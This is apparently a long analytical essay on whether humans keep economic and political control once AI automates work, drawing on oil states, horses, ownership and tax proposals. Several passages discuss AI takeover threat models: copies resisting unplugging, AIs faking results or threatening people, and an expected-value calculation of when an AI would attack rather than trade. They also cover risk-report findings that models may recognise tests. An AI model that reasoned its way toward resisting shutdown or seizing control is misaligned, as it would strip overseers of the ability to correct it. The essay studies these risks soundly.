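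Looking after people might also cost very little compared with the output of a fully automated economy. Suppose one owner reinvests 95% of their income and spends the rest on people, while everyone else reinvests 99%. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, the owner's wealth will have grown about 6,900-fold by the time everyone else's has grown 10,000-fold, so the owner's share of the economy will have fallen by less than a third. This is a good reply to the idea that competition must eventually eliminate everyone who spends money on human welfare. It is weaker evidence that people would keep control of decisions, because a company could pay its shareholders generously while none of them understood what it was doing.

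Customers also sometimes pay for safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that flying became much safer while airlines competed fiercely, because passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators set strict standards and accidents lead to expensive lawsuits. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became safer too, though some analysts think its rules grew so strict that they held the industry back. If customers valued human control in the same way, they could pay for it through higher prices. In the two-firm example, a 5% higher price would cover the oversight if each firm's annual sales equaled its capital.

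Boudry and Friederich accept that AI may be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. AI has far more uses, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few well-understood failures such as a loss of coolant, and its designers often do not know why it does what it does. Passengers also have an obvious interest in safe aircraft, whereas a customer who buys a cheaper kettle from an unsupervised factory gets all of the saving and bears almost none of the risk that people will lose control of industry.

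Firms might therefore need a rule that binds all of them. They can't always write one themselves, because competition law forbids many agreements between rivals, but legislators can. Critch acknowledges that competition over standards has sometimes produced a race to the top or the middle, and that it works differently in different industries.

The argument is strongest for hostile states, which have no common regulator and no court that can make them pay damages. A government that fears an attack may accept risks that no airline would, particularly if machines can fight faster than officers can give orders. But it also has a reason to keep people in command, because automated forces might ignore their leaders' orders, as Christiano imagines in *What failure looks like*. A government that expected this would be foolish to buy such an army.

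## Arguments about whether ownership, law and alignment keep humans in charge

Even if competition pushes people to delegate, every automated factory would still belong to somebody. Critics of the argument therefore reply that the owners can live on the returns and tell the machines what to build. If labour's share of income fell to zero, people would receive as dividends and rent what they used to receive as wages. Heirs and retired people already live this way, and they are not usually considered to have been outcompeted by their fund managers.

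This is the critics' best reply, and it contradicts premise 4. It assumes that most people own enough, states keep enforcing their ownership claims, owners can direct companies they don't understand, and the AI systems do what the owners want.

### Who owns enough?

Binder puts the value of US equipment and structures in 2017 at $34 trillion, which is about $105,000 per resident. A 5% return on that would pay each resident about $5,000 a year, too little to live on. A 30% return, which is possible in the fast-growing economy he describes, would pay more than $31,000.

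These averages don't help people who own nothing, because they have no assets to grow a thousandfold. People with small savings must cover their living costs before the boom makes them rich. Suppose wages disappear, each person spends $25,000 at the start of every year, and the rest of their savings grow by 30% a year.

| Savings when wages stop | What happens |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | The money runs out in the third year |
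| $100,000 | The money runs out in the tenth year |
| $200,000 | Savings reach about $1.4 million after ten years |

The dividing line is about $108,000 in savings, so one person could become a millionaire while a neighbour with half the savings became destitute. A modest grant of shares before wages fell could therefore help more than a generous promise made afterwards.

Later on, supporting everyone would take only a small share of the available energy. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman calculates that if machines captured 5–10% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, they would have about a million watts per person. That could power 50,000 computers as efficient as the human brain, or 10,000 human-sized robots, for each person. People now use about 2,500 watts each, so 0.25% of the million watts would sustain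 today's consumption.

Companies can also spread ownership themselves. The AI developer Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts this among the company's costly choices. One company's gift is far too small to support a population, but if every company gave 5% of its stock and the economy then grew twentyfold, the funds would own about as much as everyone together owns today.

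### Would states protect people who produce nothing?

Shares are worth something only as long as courts enforce the owner's rights. States already protect many people who produce nothing, including infants and pensioners, and large owners have a selfish reason to support that protection. If the richer half of shareholders could seize the property of the poorer half, the remaining shareholders would have a new poorer half whose property could be seized next, so anyone who might be in that group should oppose the first seizure.

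Machines that owned property might reason the same way. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract with AI, argues that the contract would benefit AI agents partly by protecting them from one another.

The argument that seizing some people's property makes everyone's property less secure fails if those seizing it agree on where to stop. Slave-owning societies had strict property law for citizens and none for slaves, and the citizens did not feel less secure as a result. Machines, or the people who controlled them, could similarly deny property rights to everyone who was no longer useful.

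Kulveit and co-authors argue that a government might also stop needing its citizens' goodwill. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for new taxes on AI before that happens. Both sides cite the oil states, some of which treat their citizens much better than others. But even the ruler of an oil state needs human soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, and machine soldiers would not have that reason to refuse.

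People could also lose their property without an open seizure. The insiders who run a company can issue cheap new shares to themselves, or sell its best factories to another company they own. If the number of shares doubled every year for ten years and insiders received all the new ones, a pensioner's stake would shrink about a thousandfold, even though she still held the same number of shares. Courts can stop such schemes today, but only if somebody understands the accounts well enough to complain.

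### Can owners direct what they cannot follow?

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines being in control as being able to set goals that are attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, airline passengers are in control even though they can't fly the plane, because they nearly always land where they meant to.

Some writers point out that discussions of losing control usually concern control of the AI itself, meaning the ability to constrain what it does. They are more interested in whether people control what matters to them, such as a reliable food supply. People can have one kind of control without the other. A farmer whose robots obey every order can still lose the harvest to a new disease, and a town could eat well for decades from a farm whose AI nobody could switch off. People can also lose control without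 any AI gaining it, for example if automated traders throw the grain market into chaos.

According to Chin and colleagues, control requires that people can set goals and change them later. People also need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and subsystems with compatible goals.

Suppose a town owns an automated farm. The residents don't need to understand the crop rotation to decide to eat less meat, notice when the shops are empty, or hire another operator if the present one fails. But if the farm drains the groundwater over 20 years while the shops stay full, they will notice too late. If all the operators run on the same AI, changing operators may not help.

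The ownership reply therefore requires only that owners can judge results and replace whoever produces bad ones, roughly as shareholders do now. They don't have to follow every decision. This works well for products like bread, whose quality is easy to judge, but badly for slow or hidden changes, such as a gradual loss of political influence. It also fails if AI systems fake the results, as in Christiano's stories.

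By this definition, people could also be content without being in control. If AI suppliers met people's every wish but people could no longer change the direction of society, they could not reset their goals.

### Do the AI systems do what their owners want?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that nobody can simply assume humans control their AI agents. An agent's goals come from its training, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions and its accumulated memories, and no person fully controls or observes the mix. The agent also makes many decisions that nobody reviews, since the point of delegating to it is to avoid reviewing each one.

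Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that if AI systems turned against their owners, they could win by outnumbering people, even with only human-level ability. Training a model takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computers to run a huge number of copies. For example, if training took 10³⁰ operations and one copy needed 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computing used for training could run about 300 million copies for a year.

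Karnofsky estimates that AI developed around 2036 could run as several hundred million copies. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, and could research how to run more copies on each computer, so their number might soon reach billions.

He thinks such a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself if people tried to unplug the servers. It would have a head start in an economy where AI already ran the power stations and robot factories. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies or governments would help, because he thinks the outcome depends on the total strength of the AIs compared with that of humans.

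That holds only if most of the AIs take the same side, which Karnofsky assumes rather than argues for. If half of them stayed loyal, people would have AIs fighting for them too. His assumption is more plausible for AIs than for human rebels, because every copy of a model shares its hidden flaws. Running the economy on several models with different training would be safer, provided they did not share the flaw or learn to cooperate against people.

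Developers have started to publish their own assessments of the danger. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to be able to do much harm covertly, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. But if such misalignment existed, it considers its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. One limitation it lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

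Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three researchers at the evaluation group METR, checked the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly lightweight, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and was subject to Anthropic's veto, although the company removed nothing.

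METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers AI that speeds up AI research. METR again found that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

These findings offer little support to the ownership reply. If a model is safe because it can't do much, its safety is not good evidence that an industry run by machines that can do nearly everything would be safe. According to METR, the part of the assurance that would still apply in such an industry is the weaker part.

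### Can people copy the machines' strategies?

Christiano has argued that if developers solved alignment, so that people had AI systems as capable and loyal as they wanted, people would probably keep their share of influence even if a few disloyal systems remained. His argument relies on what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain long-run influence, a group of people with similar resources can use a matching one.

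If unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%, people can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If the AI gets ahead by building solar farms, every group can have its own AI do the same and keep the profits. By symmetry, each group should expect to do as well as the unaligned AI, so people should expect to keep 99% of the influence. They don't need to know yet how they want to use that influence, because money and energy are useful for almost any purpose.

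This is a strong answer to the argument that competition must leave careful people behind. Christiano presents it as a plausible default rather than a proof, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important is that people may not solve alignment, and would then have no loyal AI to do the copying.

Several of the other failures arise because people need to stay alive and have other things to spend money on:

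- *Saving.* An AI might devote everything to future influence while people devote only a tenth of their resources to it. The AI's 1% would then compete with 9.9%, so it would end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano considers this a one-time advantage, and a majority could tax savers to recover some of it.
- *Threats.* An AI that doesn't need air or food could threaten to release a plague unless it received half of everything. Suppose people believed it would carry out the threat with a probability of 60%. Refusing would leave them with a 40% chance of keeping their 99%, which is worth about 40%, so they would do better to give up half. They could not make the same threat in return.
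- *Persuasion.* A loyal AI does what its owner wants, so an enemy can defeat it by changing what the owner wants. Simple ideas may also be easier to spread than the complicated things most people value.
- *Recklessness.* An AI that doesn't mind a small chance of destroying the world can try profitable experiments that careful people have to avoid.

Threats are the strongest objection to the argument from symmetry, which assumes that one side's loss is always the other's gain. In a war that could ruin everything, the side that cares less about ruin has an advantage, however few resources it starts with.

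Critics of the assumption also doubt that a loyal AI could keep up if it had to respect its owner's mistakes and wait for the owner to understand each plan. Christiano replies that an owner doesn't have to approve every step, because she can tell her AI to gather resources and make sure she stays in control of them. The reply is reasonable, but the AI must then judge for itself what counts as keeping her in control, and she can't easily check that judgment.

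Christiano also mentions that institutions can pursue aims of their own, but he thought they were still weaker than people and worried about them less than about AI. Kulveit and co-authors rank the dangers differently because, in their scenario, companies and states drift away from human interests even though each AI obeys.

### How a smaller share could lead to hunger

People can grow richer while their share of the economy shrinks, as long as machines can make more of what they need. Land is different because its supply is fixed. If everyone spends the same fraction *f* of their income on land, total income is *Y* and there are *T* hectares, the rent per hectare is

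*r* = *fY*/*T*

Suppose everyone spends the same fraction *f* of their income on land. With total income *Y* and *T* hectares of land, the price per hectare is *r* = *fY*/*T*. A person with income *y* therefore gets *fy*/*r* = *T* × (*y*/*Y*) hectares, so their share of the land equals their share of total income. Relative disempowerment could then become absolute, because people whose share of income falls get less land even if they can buy more of everything else.

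Crops now cover about an eighth of the world's ice-free land. If people's share of income fell to 1%, they would have to spend about 14 times as large a fraction of their income on land as the machine economy did to rent all of that cropland. If their share fell to 0.01%, even spending all their income on land might not be enough.

Cheaper machines could make the problem worse. In a made-up example, a hectare of wheat feeds five people and sells for $1,500, of which $1,000 covers costs other than land. A solar company could earn $40,000 from the same hectare, but its panels cost $39,500 a year, so it can offer $500 in rent, the same as the farmer pays. If robots halve the cost of the panels, the company can offer $20,250. To match that, the farmer must charge $21,250 for the wheat, about 14 times as much as before. This assumes that the machine economy buys all the extra electricity without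 the price of electricity falling.

However, food could also come from factories. The human body runs on about 100 watts, so if factories turned 5% of their electricity into food, feeding one person would take 2,000 watts. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost just under $900 a year. The wheat for one person used to cost $300, so food would become about three times as expensive rather than 14 times. The price of energy would then limit the price of food, and people would be in danger if energy became expensive as well.

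Shulman expects waste heat to be the hardest limit on Earth. If nuclear reactors produced 10¹⁶ watts, the amount that Davidson and Hadshar think solar power might supply, the heat would average about 20 watts per square metre of the planet's surface, about five times the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add much less heat, since most of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Market prices don't protect people from this danger, because a farmer who refuses to sell her land is still exposed to the same warming.

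Industry could escape these limits by moving into space. Shulman estimates that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times the Earth's energy and cooling capacity, and notes that there is little need to keep computer chips on Earth. But at the growth rates Binder calculates, factories could be competing for farmland long before most of them had left Earth.

People could protect themselves with a pension set as a share of national income, which would rise with the economy. A fixed pension of $20,000 a year would buy less as land and energy became more expensive. Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving people permanent rights to land and energy, which would protect them even if their share of income became tiny.

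Governments could also limit the resources industry uses. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues argue that AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth will learn to pursue growth too, which could harm humanity. They propose caps on resource use, because companies that become more efficient usually produce more instead of using fewer resources. If only one country capped its industry, it might fall behind its rivals, as Binder argues about bans on robots. A country can still protect its own farmland without anyone else's agreement, because land can't move abroad, but it can't protect the planet's temperature alone.

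### Should AI systems own property?

The simplest legal safeguard would be to bar AI systems from owning anything and deny them legal personhood. Everything they earned would then belong to people or companies, so AI systems could not lawfully build up fortunes and outbid humans for land.

The main objection to barring AI systems from owning property is that the rule is easy to get around. An AI that manages a company can use the company's land without owning it, and Karnofsky notes that AI systems could recruit people to rent property for them. An AI with its own goals would also have little reason to obey the law under this rule, since a court can't fine something that owns nothing.

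Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give AI systems some rights, including rights to hold property and make enforceable contracts. An AI that expects people to switch it off or retrain it whenever they like may gain by attacking first, and people who expect an attack may gain by doing the same. If these rights let the two sides trade, each has something to lose from a fight. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems have feelings.

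In a made-up example, an AI earns 10 units a year from trade, and the arrangement has a 95% chance of continuing each year. Its expected earnings are 10/0.05 = 200 units. A successful takeover would be worth 1,000 units. The AI does better to trade if an attack has a 10% chance of success, since the attack is then worth 100 units on average, but it does better to attack if the chance is 50%, which raises the average to 500.

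Giving AI systems rights could therefore help keep the peace while they and humans were fairly evenly matched. It would be less reliable once AI systems were much stronger than people and could do all the work themselves, as premises 1 and 2 describe. Property rights could also speed up relative disempowerment, because they would give AI systems a lawful way to save, invest and buy land.

Some people also fear that rights for AI would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights often conflict and that the law has long experience of resolving those conflicts. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that an AI, unlike a person, can go offline for a while without permanent harm. These answers seem good enough for a temporary shutdown, if the law lets people stop the system immediately and hold a hearing later.

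One proposal for AI rights, made in *Against Coercion*, would give AI systems inalienable ownership of the computing power they need and of their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The paper argues that if a superintelligent system broke the contract, others could enforce it because they could act just as fast. People would then depend on some AI systems to protect them from others.

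### Companies run by AI and owned by people

Arbel and colleagues propose a compromise called the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp. They begin with the problem of working out which AI did what. In their example, a man asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult agents from other companies. Three months later, the FBI comes to his door because his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

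AI systems would run an A-corp, but identifiable people would have to own it. Like any other company, it could own property, sign contracts and go to court. Every official action would need a digital certificate that only the company's authorised agents could use, so investigators could trace any contract or payment to the human owners.

Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to make AI systems more law-abiding. An AI manager needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and it would lose both if the company had to pay damages. The manager would therefore take precautions even if it cared nothing about the law. It would also choose carefully which other AI systems to give permissions to, because a disloyal one could waste the company's money. Badly run A-corps would go bankrupt, leaving stable companies with consistent goals.

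The last step could help or harm people, because consistent goals needn't be human ones. Bankruptcy would remove companies that wasted resources, but not a profitable company whose managers had stopped acting in its owners' interests. The firms in Critch's production web survive this way. Arbel and colleagues consider the objections that AI managers might suddenly turn on people and that A-corps could lead to gradual disempowerment. Their proposal is better at assigning liability for damage than at settling who sets the economy's goals.

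### Taxing the use of AI

Even if people stay in charge of the law, governments will need money to support citizens who have no wages. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

*α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is about 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, and below 10% when capital receives 90%.

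Irwin and colleagues suggest a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. AI companies already bill their customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a company would pay the government 10 cents for every dollar of tokens it sold. The cloud company that supplied the computing would check the token count. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the AI system from the inside.

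The tax would reduce the tax advantage of using software instead of employees. The revenue would go to the country where people used the AI, so countries without data centres or AI developers would receive some too.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax might discourage innovation, that the countries with the leading AI companies might block it, and that companies running models on their own computers would be hard to tax. The tax's narrow base is a more serious weakness in an automated economy. To avoid slowing investment, their proposal would tax only final consumers and exempt the AI that businesses use. If the machine economy reinvested 99% of its output, consumers would receive 1%, and a 10% tax on that 1% would raise only 0.1% of output.

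They limit their proposal to a period when people still do most of the consuming. A token tax could help then, particularly if governments used the revenue to buy shares for citizens with few savings. Once machines bought most of what other machines made, governments would have to tax capital itself, and its owners would have the means and a strong reason to resist.

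## Historical comparisons: horses, oil states and earlier machines

Nobody has run an economy without human workers, so both sides look for precedents. Pessimists point to the horse, which engines replaced almost completely, and to governments that rely on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. Optimists answer that machines have been taking over human jobs for two centuries and wages have risen greatly in that time.

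### Leontief's comparison

Wassily Leontief, who developed the input-output tables behind Binder's growth estimates, compared workers with horses several times. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used horses to show that rising labour productivity does not prove that workers' jobs are safe. As tractors spread, the harvest per remaining horse went up, even though each horse was becoming less worth keeping. Similarly, telephone companies needed several thousand operators to handle a million long-distance calls around 1949, but only a few dozen by 1979. Output per operator would keep rising as more operators lost their jobs, and would become infinite when none were left.

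Leontief developed the comparison in a chapter for the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduced. He argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle but needed people to guide them, and that computers were now taking over the guiding. He expected human labour to lose its importance, as horses had on farms. Lower wages would only delay this, in his view. Smaller rations of oats might have delayed the switch to tractors, but tractors could keep improving while horses still had to eat. He also rejected the idea that workers who lose their jobs in one industry must find work in another, since horses had not.

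### Horses before and after the engine

The Industrial Revolution increased demand for horses for more than a century. A horse can pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, but canals did not make horses redundant, because people shipped far more goods. Railways did replace some horses. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and three years after the railway opened only one was left. But passengers and freight still needed horses to get to and from the stations, and the historian F. M. L. Thompson found that the number of horses working in transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. According to the National Army Museum's *Horse power in the First World War*, Britain had just over a million horses in 1811 and more than 3 million in 1901.

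The number of working horses fell after the internal combustion engine arrived. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage quoted in The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, counts 3.25 million in England in 1901 and fewer than 2 million in 1924. A British horse census found 1.25 million in 1934, a third fewer than ten years earlier, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Fewer Horses* (1935). The number of farm horses fell more slowly, by only 28% between 1901 and 1931, according to agricultural census figures on the website A Vision of Britain.

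American farms had 26.7 million horses and mules in 1918 and fewer than 3 million by 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode, *Reshaping the Landscape*, 2001), an average fall of about 5% a year. The decline took 42 years, about the length of a working life. Tractors did not outnumber the animals until about 1954, when there were 4.7 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

Olmstead and Rhode's figures also show that tractors took over the work well before the horses disappeared.

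| Year | Farms with horses or mules | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 80% | 14% | 40% |
| 1940 | 72% | 23% | 65% |
| 1950 | 54% | 47% | 88% |
| 1959–60 | 31% | 72% | 97% |

In 1940, tractors already supplied nearly two-thirds of the power on farms, but the number of farms with horses had barely fallen. Counting those farms would therefore have understated how far the change had gone.

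The change took decades partly because early tractors were bad at most of what horses did. The first commercial models went on sale in 1902 and weighed 9 to 14 tonnes, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. The much lighter tractors of the First World War could plough but still could not work among growing maize or cotton. In 1922 International Harvester added a shaft that drove other equipment, and a few years later it brought out a tractor that could work among growing crops. Rubber tyres arrived in 1932, and a tractor small enough for a farmer who owned a single mule followed in 1934. By the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses.

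### Why comparative advantage did not save horses

A horse always had a comparative advantage in something, but that guaranteed only that its work was worth more than nothing. Suppose a tractor that cost $6 a day could plough as much as six horses. A horse's day of ploughing could then be worth no more than $1. If its feed, stabling and care cost $1.20, the farmer lost at least 20 cents for every day he kept it. Clark writes that in England there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but it was too low to pay for the feed.

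Tractors also made feed cheaper. The price of hay fell by about half between 1910 and 1930, and a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915. Olmstead and Rhode argue that these lower prices kept horses competitive for a while. But feed was only one of the costs, because people also had to groom, harness and stable the animals. US government statisticians estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving 940 million hours of field work a year compared with 1917–21, and another 760 million hours of looking after animals. For people, the equivalent would be cheap food alongside expensive housing, or a job that needs costly tools and a supervisor.

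Horses also took up land, since a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. American horses and mules consumed the crops from 93 million acres in 1915 and from 5 million in 1960, and farmers used most of the freed land to grow food and fibre for people. This resembles premise 5, since the animals lost their land to a use that paid better. However, the land then served human customers, not the tractors that replaced the horses.

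### Tabarrok's reply

Tabarrok expects AI to be an imperfect substitute for people. In *What About The Horses?*, he argues that engines, by contrast, were close to perfect substitutes for horses because they were roughly 100 times better at everything horses did. He adds that horses could not use new technology, and that when engines made people richer, people spent the money on things horses could not provide.

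The history of the tractor contradicts his claim about substitutes. For about 20 years tractors were good at ploughing but nearly useless among growing crops, and in 1940 four-fifths of the farms that had a tractor still kept horses or mules. Engines were imperfect substitutes but still replaced horses, because engineers kept fixing their shortcomings. Factories could also build engines faster than breeders could raise horses, so engines soon filled any job where they were even slightly cheaper. AI has the same advantage over people, since companies can copy it.

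Tabarrok is partly right about technology. Canals and harvesting machines did make horses more productive, and breeders made them heavier and stronger. But unlike a horse, a farmhand could learn an unfamiliar trade, such as driving a tractor. That ability helps people only while there are jobs that machines cannot learn faster than people can.

Horse numbers partly support his point about spending. The United States had 5.3 million horses in 1999, nearly all for recreation. People kept paying for horses after they no longer needed them, but only for about a fifth as many as at the peak.

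### What people have that horses lacked

The political differences are probably more important, and Leontief pointed them out. He wrote in 1979 that human beings "are not horses", since they can reason and vote. In the 1983 chapter he joked that if horses had been able to join the Republican or Democratic Party, Congress could have put the 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture and charged it to the military budget. At three acres each, they would have needed 60 million acres, about a sixth of the cropland Americans harvested at the time, and idle horses would have eaten less than working ones. Leontief thought the market alone would solve the problem of unemployed workers as it had that of unemployed horses, and he recommended shorter working hours and public payments on top of wages.

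Horses also owned nothing, and the gains from tractors went to farmers, manufacturers and everyone who bought food. If horses had owned the tractor companies, they could have lived on the dividends after losing their work. Leontief's comparison is therefore weaker for the many people who own shares, houses or pension rights, though they often own too little to live on.

Another difference is that people bred horses to meet demand. Olmstead and Rhode find that when the ratio of a grown horse's price to the cost of raising it fell permanently by 10%, breeders produced about 7–9% fewer foals per horse. In six important breeding states, the number of licensed stallions and donkey sires typically fell by more than two-thirds in the decade after 1915. The American horse population therefore shrank mainly because fewer foals were born. Federally inspected meat plants slaughtered only 6% of the horses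 and mules that disappeared from US farms in 1940, although the share rose later.

British horses fared worse. The Blue Cross, an animal charity, reported in 1952 that 719,500 farm horses had gone to slaughter since 1939, according to Jane Badger Books' *The Saving of the Railway Horse*. Charities had campaigned since the 1930s against exporting horses for meat, but the Economic History Society's *Coordinating Decline* describes how the government tolerated the meat trade, without admitting it, to get rid of horses nobody needed.

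When demand for horses fell, breeders raised fewer of them, which supported the price. The number of human workers would take generations to adjust to a fall in the value of their work, so wages could fall further than horse prices did.

The comparison with horses supports the claim that work can become worth less than the worker's upkeep. It is much weaker evidence for premise 4, because horses had no property or political rights to lose.

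### Do governments need their citizens?

Oil states are a better test of premise 4. Political scientists call a government that gets most of its income from a natural resource a *rentier state*. Such a government lacks a tax-funded government's incentive to keep its citizens productive, because it can get by without most people's money or work. Citizens who pay little tax are also in a weaker position to demand something in return.

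Michael Ross tested the theory in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, in the Middle East and elsewhere. Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil governments can keep people quiet with low taxes and generous spending. They can also afford large security forces. Fewer of their citizens move into industrial and service jobs, so fewer gain the skills and organisation to press for democracy.

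Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that comparisons between countries confuse the effect of oil with whatever else made those countries autocratic. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors struck oil there in 1938. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and asked whether it became less democratic as it relied more on resources. They found no such effect, and many of their estimates suggested that resources had helped democracy.

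Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies had kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil had hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation plausibly reconciles the results, because the theory concerns money that reaches the government. It suggests that oil helps dictators stay in power, but not that it turns established democracies into dictatorships.

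Norway is the best-known exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has saved much of the revenue in a public fund. But it is only a partial counterexample to premise 4, because its government still taxes wages and depends on people to run nearly everything.

Dictatorships with similar oil income also differ widely in how their citizens fare. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) cites Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Irwin and colleagues list Oman among the rentier states where most citizens live in abject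 poverty, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they think it will help them stay in power. If this is right, citizens may still do well under a ruler who does not need their taxes but has reason to fear them.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply the theory to AI. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can threaten their power by voting or rebelling. AI that replaces human labour would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

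In Drago and Laine's account, firms begin by hiring fewer junior staff, then automate the layers above them, until some boards find that even the chief executive slows things down. As wages disappear, governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use their systems. A school that trains future workers no longer pays for itself. Drago and Laine use this to answer people who expect teaching to remain a human job, arguing that parents may still want human teachers but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools. A state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income might also fall behind states that did not.

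They expect this curse to be stronger than the one in oil states. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI keeps improving. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers whom rulers of oil states still need. Binder reaches the same conclusion and writes that full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30% of revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They write that the curse is taking hold when other countries' accounts start to look like these. But Norway and Congo get similar shares from resources, even though Norwegians are among the best-governed people in the world and most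 Congolese are extremely poor. The measure would show that a government had come to depend less on its workers, but not whether it had begun to neglect them.

Congo is also an odd example because minerals in the ground do not pay a government anything. Drago and Laine ask how a country with $24 trillion of untapped minerals can be so poor, but war and weak institutions explain much of Congo's poverty, and they could also impoverish a country without mines.

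The theory explains incentives better than outcomes. Unemployed voters still count if leaders must win elections. Drago and Laine accept that much of this depends on institutions, so they want to strengthen democracy, build AI that helps workers before it replaces them, and give ordinary people control over AI systems of their own. They also want defences against AI catastrophes that don't require anyone to centralise power. The oil states suggest that having strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrives matters a great deal.

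### Why earlier machines raised wages

Tractors reduced the need for both horses and farm workers, but the workers fared much better. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors were saving at least 3.4 billion hours of labour a year, the work of about 1.7 million people, or nearly a quarter of the number then employed on farms. According to White, many of the people who left farming moved to the cities after the Second World War and worked in factories and services. He estimates that without the tractor the United States would have been almost 10% poorer in 1955.

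Workers gained from machines in several ways. Someone had to drive the tractor, and a driver could cultivate far more land than a man with a team of horses. Cheaper food left families with more money for other things, which other people had to make. Employers then had to compete for workers who had become more productive. As wages rose, people chose to work less. Leontief notes that the average working week in US manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s.

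The gains could take a long time to arrive. Irwin and colleagues describe Engels' pause, from about 1790 to 1830, when British output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. Power looms took work from hand-weavers, who had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Irwin and colleagues cite the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology makes most people richer only if it raises what an extra worker can produce and workers are strong enough to demand part of the increase. The Cato Institute, in a reply to Leontief, points out that the textile machines the Luddites smashed helped to lift most people above subsistence for the first time. That is true over a century, but the pause lasted about 40 years, which was the rest of a working life for a weaver who was 30 when it began.

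### When the record would stop being a guide

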